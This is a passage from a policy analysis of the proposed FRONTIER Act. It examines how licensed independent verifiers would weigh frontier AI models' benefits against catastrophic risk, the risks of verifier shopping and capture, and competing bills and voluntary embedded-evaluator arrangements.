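Loss of licence matters more because the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. A merely careless verifier would therefore risk little except its licence. Some protection is reasonable, since one claim for billions of dollars would bankrupt any small verifier, and few would enter the business without protection.

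### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The verifier has to decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill's definition, mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

Suppose two verifiers examine the same model. Both think the worst realistic attack would kill a million people and value each life at $10 million, so the harm would be $10 trillion.

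| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefits | $40 billion, counting everything users gain | $5 billion, counting only what users gain over rival models |
| Yearly chance of the attack | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Both verifiers could be competent and honest. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all the benefits or only the additional ones, and no accident record would settle whether the probability is 0.1% or 1%. Replacing either of Verifier A's estimates with Verifier B's would make the model fail.

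The definition also doesn't say whose benefits count, so a developer might include its own profits. It compares all of a model's benefits with only its catastrophic risks. Ordinary fraud that costs victims $1,000 each would not count as a catastrophic risk, however many victims there were, so the comparison would leave it out unless the verifier subtracted it when estimating the benefits.

Nor is the result a fixed level of safety. For a harm of $10 trillion, the highest permitted chance of a catastrophe is the expected benefit divided by $10 trillion:

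| Invented model | Expected yearly benefits | Highest permitted yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised research model | $1 billion | 0.01% |
| Popular assistant | $40 billion | 0.4% |
| Model used throughout the economy | $500 billion | 5% |

The most useful model could be 500 times as dangerous as the research model. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 40%. Companies with many users could therefore operate with weaker protection than companies with few, and a developer could pass by making its model more useful instead of safer.

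There is a serious case for weighing a model's benefits against its risks, since a model that helps find cures may save many lives that would be lost if it were held back. Drug regulators accept severe side effects from a cancer treatment that they would not accept from a headache pill. However, a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the risk, while the people killed by a pathogen engineered with a model's help may never have used the model and can't refuse the risk.

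A developer can also pass the test without taking cheap precautions. A model with $40 billion in benefits and $30 billion in expected harm passes, even if a $1 billion safeguard would cut the expected harm to $5 billion. A better test would also require any further safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

One part of the definition of catastrophic risk does help prevent the downward drift that relative safety rules can cause. It excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answers. However, another part of the definition uses the phrase "publicly available" to limit which assistance with weapons counts, and a developer might argue that this covers help from a free rival model.

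The Under Secretary could reduce disagreements between verifiers by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. The regulations could specify a method for estimating benefits and require a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the example, a verifier would have to report that the model passes at 0.1% but fails at 1%, so officials could see that the result depends on an uncertain guess.

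A regulation could also require every framework to include an absolute limit on risk, such as a maximum chance of a pandemic, that applies regardless of the benefits. But a developer that exceeded the limit could point out that Congress had defined acceptable mitigation by weighing benefits against risk. If Congress wants an absolute minimum standard for the worst dangers, the bill should include the power to set one.

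### Lenient verifiers, scarce experts and capture

A developer chooses its own verifier. King expects competition to improve quality, because verifiers will build track records and developers won't want to hire one that is slow or incompetent. The idea resembles "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, governments set the objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

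But a developer may also prefer a verifier that rarely objects. Suppose five verifiers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can learn their likely views in preliminary talks, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that will pass the model. If the Under Secretary picked the verifier at random, the chance of a wrongful pass would be 20%. Letting the developer choose between two names would raise that to 36% but preserve some competition.

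The bill's main remedy is the threat of losing a licence. Its ban on fees that depend on results appears only in the rules for compliance audits, so the regulations should extend it to IVOs. They should also require the Under Secretary's consent before a developer can dismiss a verifier after a critical report. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but thinks it needs truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it doesn't require a developer that decides to release a model to write down its reasons that day.

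Finding enough experts may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. If five developers each needed a team of 15, verifiers would have to find 75 people who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies that build them. King hopes that former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and staff of government safety institutes will set up IVOs. Many of the engineers may still own shares in their former employers, so a strict rule on independence would exclude some of the best candidates. It would probably be enough to require that they sell the shares and not assess a former employer for, say, two years.

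AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute said more powerful models are harder to oversee and their reasons are harder to understand. The institute wants audits for all frontier developers.

The bill lets verifiers subcontract specialised work, so one could hire a biology laboratory to run a trial, but they remain responsible for that work. King also wants Congress to invest in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that develops tests for advanced models. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for it. Shared government tests would save each verifier from inventing its own and make it easier to notice a verifier whose results were always unusually favourable.

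Regulatory capture could affect both verifiers and government officials. A verifier that gets most of its income from one developer may start to see risks as that developer does, and an Under Secretary who hopes for a job in the industry may be slow to revoke licences. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan for outside reviews. Large developers will have strong views on the regulations and many lawyers to argue for those views, though the endorsement itself isn't evidence of capture.

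To guard against this, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. State attorneys general can also opt in to receive assessment reports and referrals, so a Secretary who ignored a warning might not be able to hide it from them.

Employees could provide another check. *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents, and employees could presumably do so too. But misleading a verifier isn't a critical safety incident under the bill, and an employee who reports it isn't protected from dismissal.

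### Other ways to judge developers

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators could start work without waiting for an official's approval, and a government would find it harder to shut down a company it disliked. But the government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator did poor work.

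The two bills also differ on who acts first in an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. Until a final order follows, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Letting the order take effect first is better for stopping a model that is already attacking computer systems, but it puts a lot of trust in one political appointee. A judge could instead review each order within a few days while it stayed in force.

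Representative Josh Gottheimer favours direct government review. Developers could not choose a lenient reviewer, and officials could use classified information about weapons that a private verifier might never see. However, the government would have to hire scarce experts itself, usually at lower pay than AI companies offer. It would also need enough of them to review several releases a month, or safe models would be delayed.

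Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed federal standards. Whoever does the reviewing, common standards could settle some of the disagreement between Verifier A and Verifier B by specifying which benefits count and how to estimate the harm. But they would become outdated, which is King's main reason for keeping technical details out of the law. The FRONTIER Act could include common standards if the Under Secretary wrote them as regulations and updated them every year.

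Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system after certain incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably would not have covered that break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

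Some outside scrutiny has begun without a law requiring it. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors, AP reported. Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further by letting evaluators work inside their companies.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact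 confidential information and ask for delays. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had feared that it would abandon its plan to host outside auditors, so the agreements are a reassuring sign.

Embedded evaluators can notice things that might not appear in a twice-yearly report, such as a safety team that stops raising objections. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and neither company has promised to obey its evaluators. METR works at both companies, which lets it compare them but shows how few organisations can do this work.

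The arrangements could still become part of a common minimum. A law could let an embedded evaluator apply for an IVO licence if it met the rules on independence and the developer could no longer limit the evaluator's scope or end its access without the Under Secretary's consent. Google, Meta and xAI would then have to accept the same scrutiny, and Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer withdraw when a report was unfavourable.

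### Where the bill stands

In early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. The House referred it on 23 July to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. In September, Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote on a combined package in December, Saxena reported. Instead, Representative Trahan began to rework the bill and may go ahead without him. Her version would narrow the bill's pre-emption of state laws and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

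Democrats take over both houses in January 2027. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone to chair the committee with primary responsibility for the bill. Lieu, who joins the House leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so Trahan's version will compete with one from her own party.

Both parties have shown interest in rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, so a bill would need at least four Republican votes. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. If he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate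 and two-thirds of the House.
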